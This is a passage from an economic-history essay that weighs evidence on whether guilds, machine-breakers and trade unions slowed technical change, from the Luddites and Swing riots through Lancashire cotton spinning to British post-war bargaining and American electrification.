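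A list of banned machines is biased evidence, because a council's ban on a lathe left a record but a guild's adoption of one usually did not. The success of Amsterdam and Leiden is also inconclusive, since thriving cities may have found it easier to do without guilds. But workers could learn the skills that Epstein valued without a guild that could restrict entry. *The Trouble with Guilds*, which judges the evidence to be mostly against guilds, reports the argument that Britain's were weak enough for fast-growing trades to take on extra apprentices quickly. If so, Britain had the apprenticeships that its supply of skilled mechanics depended on, with fewer of the restrictions.

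### The Luddites and Captain Swing

British workers without a powerful guild could still break machines. The Luddites, who claimed to follow a mythical Ned Ludd, did so in the Midlands and the north of England between 1811 and 1816. Many objected to how employers used machines rather than to new technology. The stocking-knitters of Nottinghamshire attacked knitting frames, a design about two centuries old, because employers were using them to make shoddy goods and cut rates of pay. The croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth by hand, did face replacement by gig mills, which raised the nap of the cloth, and by shearing frames.

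The government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, and Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812. Machines still spread in Yorkshire, where the number of gig mills rose from 5 in 1806 to 72 in 1817, according to figures cited in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963).

The rural Swing riots were the largest wave of unrest in English history. They began in Kent in August 1830 and grew to more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, which people blamed on an imaginary "Captain Swing". Threshing, or separating grain from its husk, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

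*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth 2020) tested whether the machines caused the riots. It identified where farmers had adopted machines from advertisements in 118,758 issues of regional newspapers and from agricultural surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of the others. That comparison could mislead in either direction, since farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, and poor parishes may have had other reasons to riot.

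Differences in soil help show whether threshing machines contributed to unrest. Early machines threshed only wheat profitably, and British farmers found wheat hard to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with only light soil had about twice as many machines as parishes with only heavy soil, for reasons unrelated to the labourers' temper. The light-soil parishes also had more riots in 1830, although the two kinds of parish had seen similar levels of unrest before.

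The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A simple comparison associates each machine with about 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots, while the estimate based on soil gives 6.4 to 6.6. The soil-based estimate would mean that the roughly 600 machines in the data caused about 3,800 riots, more than took place. This is probably because the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and Caprettini and Voth found advertisements for them in only 36 of these, so each recorded machine probably stands for several. The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through machines, but the poor harvest of 1830 might have hit wheat parishes harder whether or not they had machines.

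Mokyr says that the Swing riots slowed the spread of threshing machines, but that handloom weavers, who faced at least as serious a threat and rioted in the 1820s, failed to slow the power loom. An earlier discussion-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas where the Swing riots took place, but the abstract of the published article drops this claim. If it is right, resistance reduced local invention as well as the spread of machines, whereas the other cases show only that machines arrived late or went elsewhere.

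### What the workers stood to lose

The machine breakers had reason to doubt that they would share in the gains. Robert Allen estimated that between 1780 and 1840 British output per worker rose by 46% but real wages rose by only 12%, a gap he called "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, an opinion piece, disputes this pessimistic view. It cites one study that found large material gains after 1820 and another that found little change in labour's share of income between 1820 and 1870. It also attributes low incomes to war debts and bad harvests, and points out that productivity grew too slowly to produce large gains for anyone.

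Both studies start in 1820, however, so they offer little evidence on the first four decades of Allen's period, which include the whole Luddite movement. Slow productivity growth can explain why wages rose slowly, but not why they rose more slowly than output. Even if average wages had kept pace with output, the average would not have shown the losses of people whose trade disappeared. Handloom weavers' earnings fell by well over half between 1805 and 1830. Mokyr reports that older artisans mostly stayed out of the factories, which relied heavily on children and teenagers, who learned the work more easily and accepted the discipline. Any gains to the weavers' children did not restore the weavers' own income.

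The Luddites' more general fear, that machines would permanently reduce the demand for labour, turned out to be wrong. Nineteenth-century Britain had no long-term rise in structural unemployment. But a weaver could still be right to fear that machines would harm his own prospects.

The geography of the Swing riots also suggests that people resisted when they had few alternatives. The association between machines and riots was a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing centres as in the other half. This was presumably because labourers who lost their winter work there could look for jobs in town. The association was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers had kept a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive because they could not use the soil method on the smaller samples.

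Britain offered people harmed by mechanization some protection through the Poor Law, which required parishes to support the destitute. According to research Mokyr cites, this prevented riots. The relief was a crude form of the compensation that the ribbon weavers in the example never received. By 1830, however, the system was under severe strain.

### Why resistance mostly failed in Britain

The clearest change in British policy was the repeal of old laws that protected existing methods. A statute of 1551 had banned the gig mill, and the authorities enforced it until the last decades of the eighteenth century. Parliament repealed it in 1809 after furious lobbying by both sides. In 1813 and 1814 it also repealed the parts of the Elizabethan Statute of Artificers that let magistrates set wages and required a seven-year apprenticeship. Workers who had petitioned Parliament to enforce these laws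 no longer had a legal way to stop the machines. The state used soldiers and executions against those who turned to violence. After the Swing riots, a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though it spared most of the condemned.

France had weaker governments than Britain for much of the period and, in Mokyr's view, more successful resistance. Papermakers used sabotage and arson to delay a machine that beat rags into pulp. Armourers opposed Honoré Blanc's method of making muskets with interchangeable parts, which later became known as the "American System". Britain faced resistance too, so Mokyr attributes its advantage to a government that consistently sided with the innovators. He concedes that the size of the difference between the two countries is hard to measure.

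Few of the workers who lost out could vote for the Parliament that overruled them. The Victorian jurist Henry Maine concluded that universal suffrage would have prevented most of the inventions of the Industrial Revolution. The economist Albert Hirschman dismissed the argument as absurd and said events soon disproved it. Mokyr thinks democracy could be less open to new techniques in some circumstances, and the voting model implies the same. But guilds blocked machines when few people could vote, so a narrow electorate did not guarantee progress.

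A government also has less resistance to overcome if a ban no longer helps the people who want it. Desmet and Parente's explanation of why guilds lost the ability to block new techniques in the eighteenth century, and not earlier, starts with the size of the market. A machine has a fixed cost, so in a small market nobody wants to buy one and craftsmen have nothing to resist. In a larger market the machine would be profitable, but not by enough to overcome a guild's resistance. In a still larger market, the potential profits are large enough to overcome it.

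In later work with Avner Greif, they argued that market size alone could not explain industrialisation, because China had large markets and industrialised long after England. They put more weight on competition between the towns that guilds controlled. In the ribbon example, the ban is worth £12 a year to each weaver only while customers have to buy in town. If a neighbouring town adopts the loom and sells its cheap ribbon there, the weavers lose their customers whether or not their own council bans the machine, and some of them would do better to learn to use it. When Desmet, Greif and Parente fitted their model to historical data on how closely towns competed, it reproduced the timing of the Industrial Revolution and of the "Great Divergence", in which western Europe pulled far ahead of China. Comparing England and China is a weak test of the model, since the two countries differed in many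 other ways.

The British cases fit the mechanism, however. Britain had no internal tariffs, so cloth from a town that used machines could undersell cloth from one that did not. The woollen industry declined in the West Country, where workers organised well against machinery, while Yorkshire's mechanised, so local resistance could determine where in Britain machines were used but could not stop the country from adopting them.

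Competition of this kind protects new techniques only if no higher authority bans them everywhere. The 1551 statute covered all of England, so no town there could legally gain an advantage by using the gig mill until enforcement lapsed more than two centuries later.

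## Britain from 1870 to 1979: whether labour institutions held back innovation

By 1814 Parliament had repealed the old rules on wages and apprenticeship, but skilled workers organised again in trade unions, which gained secure legal status in 1871. Over the next century several neighbours overtook Britain, which had been the richest country in Europe. Many historians have linked this relative decline to the unions, and sceptics often cite Britain as proof that rigid labour institutions can stall an inventive country. Crafts (2016) measures the decline against the world's leading economies, but average living standards in Britain itself eventually rose sixfold.

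### The size and timing of the slowdown

In 1982 Charles Feinstein and co-authors estimated that British TFP growth fell from 0.7% a year in 1873–1899 to zero in 1899–1913. They called this a *climacteric*, or turning point. A popular explanation was that the age of steam had ended before the age of electricity began. *The Pre-1914 UK Productivity Slowdown* (Crafts and Mills, 2019) repeated the calculation with revised data and found a milder fall, from 0.81% to 0.42%. It also found a larger break in labour productivity growth in the 1870s.

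| Period | Growth in output per worker, 1982 estimate | Growth in output per hour, 2019 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1856–1873 | 1.3% | 2.06% |
| 1873–1899 | 1.2% | 1.18% |
| 1899–1913 | 0.5% | 0.84% |

The estimates for the years before 1873 differ mainly because average working hours fell by about 10% between the mid-1850s and the mid-1870s, so output per hour grew faster than output per worker. Hours then hardly changed until the end of the century, and the two measures grew at nearly the same rate. The slowdown of the 1870s is therefore large in output per hour but very small in output per worker.

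The end of steam explains little of either slowdown. Steam's contribution to productivity growth in industry rose after 1870, and Crafts and Mills estimate that its contribution to growth in the whole economy fell by only 0.1 percentage points a year. They attribute almost 95% of the slowdown in output per worker after 1873 to agriculture and mining, but output per worker barely slowed, so this can't explain the much larger slowdown in output per hour.

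The timing of the slowdown fits poorly with an explanation based on unions. Union membership rose from about 1.6 million in 1892 to over 4 million in 1913, yet Crafts and Mills find that the trend growth of output per hour fell only from 0.91% in 1897 to 0.75% in 1913. Most of the slowdown came earlier, when unions were much smaller. However, membership is an imperfect measure of unions' control over workshops, since a small craft union could have a lot of power in one trade.

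Britain's loss of its lead is a separate matter from its slowdown. The United States grew faster after 1870, and the Economics Observatory puts American productivity at double the British level before 1914, crediting capital-intensive technology and large companies run by professional managers. But Stephen Broadberry found that American manufacturing workers had already been producing about twice as much as their British counterparts for decades. He concluded that the United States and Germany overtook Britain mainly by moving people out of farming and improving their services. German manufacturing had roughly matched British productivity by 1913, but the German economy as a whole did not pull ahead until well after the Second World War. Craft control of factories can therefore explain, at most, why Britain failed to close an old gap with American industry or why it lost ground in particular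 trades.

### The case against craft control

Elbaum and Lazonick (1984), in *The Decline of the British Economy*, gave the best-known version of the institutional explanation. They argued that British institutions that took shape in the nineteenth century, when many small firms competed and few had much control over their markets, later stopped firms from adopting modern mass production.

The argument starts with how easily small firms could enter an industry. Lazonick (1983), in *Industrial Organization and Technological Change*, reports that in the late nineteenth century a weaving firm needed only £20 to £50 of capital per employee. Its owner could rent space and power in a shed shared by about four firms and buy second-hand looms from failed businesses. Most cotton firms only spun or only wove, and traded yarn through the Manchester Exchange, so they had little need for a large managerial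 staff.

Employers therefore left much of the daily running of workshops to skilled men, who supervised assistants and trained newcomers. Unions of these workers negotiated *wage lists*, which fixed the pay for each type of work across a town or district. Suppose a list pays a weaver one shilling for a length of cloth. If a better loom lets her weave twice as many lengths, she earns twice as much, but the labour cost of each length stays the same. To lower that cost, her employer has to change the list. Small firms could seldom do that alone.

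Managers who could not easily change pay or the number of machines per worker had less to gain from redesigning production. They also lacked the staff to do so, and their firms were too small to be sure of selling long runs of a standard product. Each obstacle made the others harder to remove. Elbaum and Lazonick also blamed British schools, banks and government policy, so their thesis is broader than the claim that unions stopped progress.

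In engineering, employers defeated a powerful craft union. New machine tools let less skilled people do work that had required a trained fitter or turner. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers demanded that only its members run the machines, at craft wages. In July 1897, during a campaign for an eight-hour day in London, a new federation of employers locked out the union's members. The union conceded in January 1898. Under the settlement, employers could choose who worked each machine, hire non-members and pay by the piece.

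If craft control had been the main obstacle, engineering firms should have reorganised quickly after defeating the union in 1898. The historian Jonathan Zeitlin found that they mostly used their victory to get more out of existing methods, through piecework and cheaper labour, and rarely rebuilt their workshops along American lines. Elbaum and Lazonick could reply that the firms still lacked the managers and markets needed for such a change, but that would make the union only one obstacle among several, and perhaps not the most important.

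### Mules and rings in Lancashire

Cotton spinning offers the most detailed test of the thesis. A *mule* spun about five feet of yarn, stopped to wind it and began again. A *ring frame* spun and wound continuously, and each spindle made about 45% more yarn per hour. Fairly well-paid men operated the mules, and lower-paid women operated the rings. According to Lazonick, 87% of American spindles were rings in 1913 but only 19% of British ones, even though British engineering firms were exporting ring frames worldwide.

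Rings also had disadvantages. They put more strain on the cotton, so they needed a better grade. British mills rarely used them for fine yarn. The trade measured fineness by the *count*, the number of 840-yard lengths in a pound of yarn, and called anything up to 40 coarse. Rings were also less convenient for *weft*, the thread that a shuttle carries between the *warp* threads, which the loom holds in place. A weaver could put a package of mule weft straight into the shuttle of an ordinary power loom, but ring weft needed rewinding first.

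Early writers blamed conservative mill owners for Lancashire's slow switch from mules to rings. In 1969 Lars Sandberg compared the costs of the two machines and concluded that Lancashire firms chose sensibly, moving to rings for yarn counts up to about 40 and keeping mules for finer yarn. The skilled men who ran mules also earned less relative to unskilled women than they did in New England, so a British mill saved less by switching. Sandberg found unions unimportant to the choice in Lancashire, where the mule spinners' union was less obstructive than its American counterpart.

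Lazonick accepted that managers responded correctly to their costs but disputed Sandberg's figures. A mule produced a package of yarn alone, whereas a ring wound its yarn onto a wooden bobbin that weighed twice as much as the yarn. Sending one pound of yarn therefore meant carrying three pounds to the weaver and two pounds of empty bobbins back, five times the yarn's own weight in total. Sandberg had estimated that the labour savings from rings were five times the extra transport cost. Lazonick put them less than 25% above it, before allowing for bobbins that were never returned. A company that spun and wove on one site would have avoided these transport costs, so he blamed the division of the industry into separate firms. In his view, mill owners managed well within that structure but failed as entrepreneurs because they never changed it.

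Gary Saxonhouse and Gavin Wright challenged this in 1984, using surviving records from six of the eight makers of textile machinery. Japanese spinning firms adopted rings even though most were separate from weaving firms, while integrated mills in Russia and Canada kept buying mules. Lancashire manufacturers also made rings that spun onto light paper tubes, which should have sold well if the weight of the bobbin had been decisive, but local mills hardly bought any. Saxonhouse and Wright thought raw cotton mattered most, because the mule could make good use of cheap grades. Lazonick answered that paper tubes did not help firms introduce rings and automatic looms together.

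Leunig (2000), in *New Answers to Old Questions*, noticed that a spinning mill with enough weavers nearby could avoid heavy transport costs without owning looms. He compared spinning with weaving capacity in each district, using a 1906 government enquiry to which 967 cotton firms replied. About 36% of Lancashire's coarse yarn came from integrated firms, 33% from specialised spinners with weavers close by, and only 31% from spinners without enough local customers. Blackburn's specialised spinning mills had an average of 28 weaving mills within half a mile.

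Leunig then estimated what each group had bought since 1880. Rings made up 75% of the integrated firms' investment in coarse spinning and 71% in districts with plenty of weavers, but only 18% in Oldham, where spinners far outnumbered weavers. Transport costs therefore did discourage rings, but having separate spinning and weaving firms hardly mattered if their mills were close together.

This comparison is inexact, partly because Leunig had no direct figure for coarse yarn's share of the integrated firms' investment and assumed it was 80%. Ciliberto (2010), in *Were British Cotton Entrepreneurs Technologically Backward?*, puts the coarse share of their spindles at 76% in 1890 and 65% in 1910. Using those shares would raise the estimate of the integrated firms' preference for rings to between 80% and 93%. The districts with plenty of weavers also contained many integrated firms. If these behaved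 like integrated firms elsewhere, the specialised spinners around them chose rings only about half to three fifths of the time. That would still be about three times Oldham's rate, but integration would have had more influence than Leunig thought.

Leunig calculated that removing the extra transport cost would have cut the number of mule spindles across the industry by only 8%. Demand for fine yarn and for exports mattered more, and kept a little over half of Lancashire's yarn on mules. In the 1906 data, 44% of its yarn was finer than count 40, compared with 8% in the United States. Lancashire also exported a good deal of yarn, for which heavy bobbins were impractical.

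Ciliberto followed individual firms through trade directories from 1885 to 1910, whereas earlier studies had used totals for towns or the whole industry. In 1887, eight of the first nine firms to report rings were specialised firms that only spun yarn, as were 23 of the first 25. Specialised firms made up about 60% of Lancashire firms that did any spinning in 1884, according to counts reproduced by Lazonick, so they were adopting rings sooner than integrated firms. Almost no firms changed their structure when they adopted rings. Seven did, and five of these gave up either spinning or weaving.

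Integrated firms caught up after 1902. They made up half of the 221 firms that first reported rings between then and 1910. By 1910, about a third of all spinning firms had rings. Ciliberto suggests that the integrated firms were preparing for the automatic loom, which reached Britain in 1902 and needed the stronger yarn that rings produced. However, only 1.25% of Lancashire's looms were automatic by 1914, so most of these firms can't have completed such a plan before the war. The late surge fits Lazonick's claim that integration helped firms to combine new machines, but the early years don't fit his claim that specialisation was the main barrier to rings.

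### What unions changed in the cotton mills

None of these studies shows a union vetoing the ring frame. Organised workers affected the choice of machine mainly through wages. Leunig argues that the mule stayed competitive for weft, though not for warp, because mule spinners moderated their wage demands. If skilled workers accept lower pay, an employer has less reason to replace them, so a flexible union can slow the spread of a new machine just as a rigid one can. The country loses little in that case, because the old technique has become cheaper to use.

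The labour explanation is stronger for weaving. In 1914, 40% of American looms were automatic, compared with 1–2% of British looms. Automatic looms saved labour only if each weaver could look after many of them, and the unions limited the number. When Ashton Brothers, a large firm that both spun and wove, introduced Britain's first automatic looms in 1903, it agreed with the weavers' union on ten per weaver. In 1908, after a thirteen-week dispute, the firm got twenty. The union could delay the change and influence its terms. A large firm could still win, but few Lancashire firms could have survived such a dispute alone.

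Lazonick explains that wage lists also encouraged managers to use poor yarn. When a thread broke, the weaver stopped to repair it and earned less that day, while her employer paid the same rate for each finished length. The employer lost some output while the loom was idle, but ordinary Lancashire looms were so cheap that this mattered little. Spinning mills therefore bought cheaper cotton, which suited the mule, and weaving mills could not rely on finding yarn strong enough for automatic looms.

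After the First World War the most visible resistance came from owners. Lancashire's export markets shrank, and in the late 1920s the Bank of England backed a scheme to merge weak spinning firms into the Lancashire Cotton Corporation. Directors resisted because they would lose control of their companies. John Maynard Keynes remarked that the directors themselves would have to approve the dismissal of most directors. By 1930 the banks had forced 96 firms into the corporation by threatening to cut off their credit, but the corporation then struggled to manage them.

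Modern machinery would not have saved most of the industry's jobs. Leunig points out that New England's industry, which had ring spinning and large integrated mills, also collapsed between the wars under competition from places with lower wages. Better machines might still have helped the part of Britain's industry that survived. By 1960 output per worker in spinning was 30% to 60% higher in France, Germany and the Netherlands than in Britain, although mills there spun finer yarn on average.

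### Managers, chemists and old machines

The economist Deirdre McCloskey defended British managers more generally, arguing in 1970 that the Victorian economy had grown about as fast as its labour, capital and available techniques allowed. To test whether managers had been incompetent, she and others estimated how much profit firms had lost by refusing foreign techniques. In iron and steel, she found no large gap between British and American productivity. Nicholas Crafts disputed her conclusion about the economy as a whole in a 1979 reply.

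Even if a manager passes McCloskey's test, the institutions around him may still have held back innovation. A specialised spinner in Oldham may have been right to buy mules, given his customers and transport costs, even if rings would have been more profitable in a differently organised industry. Lazonick thought that good entrepreneurs should have changed these constraints. To show that they failed, he would have to show that an affordable reorganisation was available at the time. The success of specialised spinners near Blackburn suggests that wholesale integration was less necessary than he believed.

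Weak technical education is a more plausible explanation than craft control for Britain's lag in chemicals and electrical goods. William Perkin made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in London in 1856, but by 1913 German firms made more than four fifths of the world's supply. German universities and technical colleges trained many chemists, and the dye companies employed them in research laboratories. Britain had fewer trained chemists and relied more on apprenticeship, which suited machine building better than organic chemistry. German and American companies also took the lead in electrical engineering, and their subsidiaries owned some of the largest electrical factories in Britain. These industries had few established crafts, so union rules can hardly explain why Britain fell behind in them.

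An early start also left Britain with a lot of old machinery. Suppose yarn from a paid-off mule costs 10 pence a pound in cotton, wages and fuel. A new ring frame cuts that to 8 pence but adds 3 pence a pound for the machine. The owner saves a penny a pound by keeping the mule, although a mill that had to buy a machine either way might choose the ring. Mules could last for 50 years, so they could delay the switch for decades. According to Lazonick, British yarn production rose by half between 1946 and 1951 with no gain in labour productivity, as mills made profits on equipment they had written off long before.

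Leunig estimates that mules made up 82% of Oldham's investment in coarse spinning between 1880 and 1906, when the town was expanding fast. Owning old machinery explains why mills were slow to replace it, but not why they bought new mules. The town's shortage of nearby weavers is a better explanation.

### Several unions and weak competition after 1945

Britain grew faster after 1945 than it had before 1914, but its neighbours grew even faster. Crafts describes 1950 to 1973 as a period of serious relative decline, by the end of which Britain's European peers had overtaken it in income and productivity. He calls this an "avoidable but understandable" failure.

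By then many British factories had to bargain separately with several unions, because each craft had its own. Separate bargaining can discourage investment even when each union's demand is reasonable. Suppose a machine costs £100,000 and will earn £150,000 after running costs. Once the company has bought the machine, it can't get its money back, so workers can demand a share of the earnings. If a single union asks for £40,000, the company still makes a profit of £10,000. If three unions each ask for £20,000, the company loses £10,000. A company that expects this will not buy the machine. Economists call this a *hold-up problem*. It is worse with several unions because none of them bears the full loss when its demand prevents an investment.

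Charles Bean and Nicholas Crafts tested this idea in 1996 by comparing productivity growth across British industries. They found that bargaining with several unions reduced TFP growth by roughly one percentage point a year from the 1950s to the 1970s, and that this effect disappeared after 1979. The reduction was large relative to TFP growth in many industries, which was only a few per cent a year.

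The result concerns how many unions a company faced, so it doesn't show that unions in general reduce growth. It is also only a correlation, and the old industries with the most separate crafts, such as shipbuilding, had other reasons to grow slowly, including new competitors abroad. The penalty disappeared after 1979, which makes it less likely that a fixed weakness of those industries caused it. But a deep recession, new union laws and stronger competition all arrived within a few years of one another, so we can't tell from the timing which of them removed the penalty.

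In *British Relative Economic Decline Revisited*, Crafts gives a larger role to weak competition, which he argues undermined productivity from the 1930s to the 1970s. Britain introduced a general tariff in 1932, and many industries fixed prices through cartels that remained lawful until a 1956 Act. A protected company can stay in business despite high costs. Its shareholders may be too scattered to press for changes, and its unions can bargain for part of the extra profit or for an easier pace of work. Where competition is strong, there is less profit to share, and both sides risk losing the business. The same union rules may therefore do more harm in a protected market than in an open one.

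Stephen Broadberry and Crafts developed this argument in several studies of British industry. They argued that governments after 1945 had weakened the pressure to improve, partly because ministers wanted unions to restrain wages and so avoided confronting them over working practices. George Symeonidis's later work supports the part about cartels. He compared industries affected by the 1956 Act with industries that had not fixed prices, and concluded that collusion had slowed labour productivity growth. This is better evidence than the observation that Britain had both cartels and slow growth, because the industries he compared were all under the same national system of labour law.

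Nick Tiratsoo and Jim Tomlinson argued that there was little evidence of widespread restrictive practices on the shop floor and that managers deserved more of the blame for ignoring American methods. Alan Booth questioned whether British manufacturing had failed at all during the long boom. These criticisms count against treating well-known stories of obstruction as typical, though they do not remove the statistical penalty that Bean and Crafts found. Managers' complaints are also poor evidence of how common such practices were, since managers had an interest in blaming someone else.

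### Strong unions in West Germany and Sweden

Other countries combined strong unions with faster growth. By Angus Maddison's figures, output per person between 1950 and 1973 rose by about 5% a year in West Germany, 3.1% in Sweden and 2.4% in Britain. West Germany started much poorer after the war, so rebuilding and catch-up growth could raise its output quickly. Sweden is the better comparison, because in 1950 it was already about as rich as Britain. About two thirds of Swedish workers belonged to a union around 1970, compared with just under half of British workers, so if stronger unions simply meant slower growth, Sweden should have grown more slowly than Britain.

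West German unions generally covered whole industries. A car factory dealt with the metalworkers' union whether its employees were welders, electricians or labourers, and the union could not strike over the terms of a wage agreement while it was in force. Elected works councils handled many questions about how to organise work inside the factory, which gave workers a recognised way to object to a change without stopping production. A company could therefore invest with less fear that another craft union would soon demand new terms.

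In Sweden, the main union confederation and the employers bargained nationally. From the 1950s the unions pursued similar pay for similar work, whatever a company's profits. Suppose two factories both paid 10 kronor an hour, but after other costs an hour's work produced goods worth 9 kronor at one and 14 at the other. The weaker factory would have to improve or close, while the stronger one would keep the gain from its better methods and could expand. Under local bargaining, workers at the weaker factory might have accepted lower pay to keep it open, while those at the stronger one demanded more. The Swedish state paid for retraining and helped displaced workers move. This gave them some protection against the losses that had led earlier workers to break machines.

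West Germany and Sweden also differed from Britain in training, finance and dependence on exports, so neither comparison isolates the effect of bargaining. Swedish growth also slowed in the 1970s. But both countries are evidence against the view that strong unions by themselves stop firms from adopting better techniques. They fit Bean and Crafts's finding that the damage came from several unions bargaining separately. A member of a broad industrial union could move to a new machine and remain in the same union. In a British shipyard, moving work from boilermakers to shipwrights might raise output but shrink the boilermakers' union, so its officials had good reason to oppose the change.

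## The United States from 1870 to 1970: fast growth and the slow arrival of electric power

*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) estimates that American TFP grew by 1.3% a year from 1899 to 1941. British TFP growth had never exceeded 0.8% a year during the Industrial Revolution or its aftermath. British manufacturing workers produced half as much per hour as American ones in 1899 and only 37% as much in 1938. Output per hour in German manufacturing also slipped, from 60% of the American level in 1909 to 45% in 1936, so institutions peculiar to Britain can explain only part of its lag.

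### Growth by period

The economist Robert Gordon describes American growth from the 1890s to the early 1970s as "one big wave". In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he estimates that total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 0.46% a year from 1890 to 1920 and by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970. TFP made up 31% of the growth in output per hour in the first period, which implies that output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year. In the second period, output per hour grew by 2.82% a year, according to Crawford's *If progress has stalled, we need to know why*. Gordon attributes the wave to four groups of "great inventions": electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals and medicines, and new forms of communication and entertainment.

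Historians had long relied on John Kendrick's 1961 estimate that TFP grew 1.7% a year from 1899 to 1941. Kendrick allowed for workers moving into better-paid occupations, but not for rising education within each occupation. Between 1900 and 1938, the share of Americans aged 14 to 17 in high school rose from 11% to 68%. Bakker and colleagues count a better-educated worker as more labour, in proportion to pay. If high-school graduates earn 25% more than other workers, for example, each graduate counts as one and a quarter workers. Labour then accounts for more of the growth in output, which leaves less for TFP. By this method, TFP accounts for 60% of the growth in output per hour, better workers for 26% and extra capital for 14%. In a famous 1957 paper, Robert Solow had attributed seven eighths of growth in output per hour to technical change.

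The table shows the revised estimates of annual TFP growth, with official figures for the private economy after 1948.

| Period | Private economy | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 0.93% | 0.7% |
| 1909–1919 | 0.64% | 0.0% |
| 1919–1929 | 1.63% | 4.7% |
| 1929–1941 | 1.86% | 2.3% |
| 1948–1960 | 1.98% | – |
| 1960–1973 | 2.21% | – |

Growth roughly doubled after 1919 and then rose slightly over the next half-century. This supports Gordon's view that the decades after 1920 were exceptional, although the acceleration is milder than in his figures.

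The economic historian Alexander Field argued in 2003 that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the 20th century, despite the Depression. Using Kendrick's data, he found that TFP outside farming grew by 2.31% a year from 1929 to 1941. He later raised this to 2.78% to adjust for unemployment, which was still 9.9% in 1941. Firms in a slump keep machines they are not fully using, which makes them look less productive than they are. He estimated that TFP in 1941 would have been 5.6% higher at full employment, which adds almost half a percentage point a year over the 12 years.

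Bakker and colleagues reject the adjustment. The unemployment figure included people in government relief jobs, and without them it falls to about 6%, which would shrink Field's correction to 2.1%. Hourly earnings in manufacturing also rose by 10.6% in 1941, which suggests employers were already short of workers. TFP growth in the 1930s would exceed that of the 1960s only with a correction as large as Field's. Even with no correction, TFP grew faster in the 1930s than in the 1920s.

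These decades are also evidence against a simple version of the sceptics' argument about unions. The New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of reforms after 1933, greatly increased workers' bargaining power. Union membership rose from about a tenth of American workers in the early 1930s to about a third in the mid-1950s, and TFP grew faster after this change than before it. Unions may still have slowed this growth, but by less than the country's other advantages raised it. The United States had a large home market in which competition stayed fairly strong. Its industry also spent ten times as much on research and development as British industry in 1930, although its economy was only about four times as large.

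### Great inventions and ordinary industries

As in Britain during the Industrial Revolution, rapid progress in a small industry did little for national TFP growth. Spectator entertainment, which included the cinema, had the fastest TFP growth from 1899 to 1941, at 5.5% a year, but it added 0.03 percentage points to national TFP growth because it made up half a per cent of the economy. Wholesale and retail trade made up 14% of the economy, so it added 0.22 points, more than any other industry, even though its TFP grew by 1.6% a year.

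Bakker and colleagues calculate that the industries linked to Gordon's great inventions contributed 38% of TFP growth over the whole period. Almost half of that came from wholesale and retail trade, which Gordon's scheme includes partly because supermarkets depended on the car. If trade is excluded, the share falls to 21%.

This calculation leaves out gains in industries that used the inventions. To estimate these, Bakker and colleagues compared manufacturing industries in the 1920s and found that TFP accelerated more where firms had added more electric motors per hour of labour. With this effect included, electricity contributed 0.23 percentage points of the decade's 1.63% annual growth, or about 14%.

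David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, give electricity a larger role. They point out that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main manufacturing industry groups in the 1920s, which suggests a common cause. A comparison between industries can't detect a benefit that all of them received equally, so the 14% estimate may be too low. It may also be too high, if well-run industries both bought more motors and improved for other reasons. David and Wright don't think electricity alone explains the surge. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and workers changed jobs less often, which suited factories where interruptions were expensive.

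A wave of invention in the late nineteenth century preceded the rise in productivity growth by several decades. It appears in Kelly and colleagues' index of breakthrough patents, which picks out patents that differ from earlier ones and resemble later ones, and it included many electrical and transport inventions. The index shows a second wave in the 1920s and 1930s, when chemicals and electricity were prominent, and a third that began after 1980. TFP grew fastest between 1948 and 1973, when the index was comparatively low. *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (Krugman 2026) also finds it notable that radical new technologies did not drive the post-war boom. One plausible explanation is that firms were still putting the inventions of earlier decades to use.

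### From one large motor to one on each machine

Electric power is the best-documented example of such a lag. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs how American factories adopted it, relying mainly on engineers' reports and trade journals of the time.

In a typical steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these *line shafts* to shorter shafts, and from there to the machines. All the shafts turned whenever the engine ran, even if most machines were idle, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done.

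American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Most early adopters replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam some distance upriver, but work on the factory floor went on as before.

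In the 1890s some firms went further and divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Engineers called this *group drive*. The General Electric works in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. A manager could shut down one department while another worked overtime, and a factory could have wings that long shafts could not easily reach. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so group drive saved less than 1% of the total.

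The last step was *unit drive*, with a motor on every machine. It usually cost more to install than group drive because it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. Each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, whereas a shared motor only had to meet the group's average load plus a margin. The main advantage of unit drive was that machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so managers could arrange them in the order of the work and move materials a shorter distance. With no belts overhead, there was room for travelling cranes and better lighting. Roofs could be lighter, and firms could extend a building without redesigning the power system.

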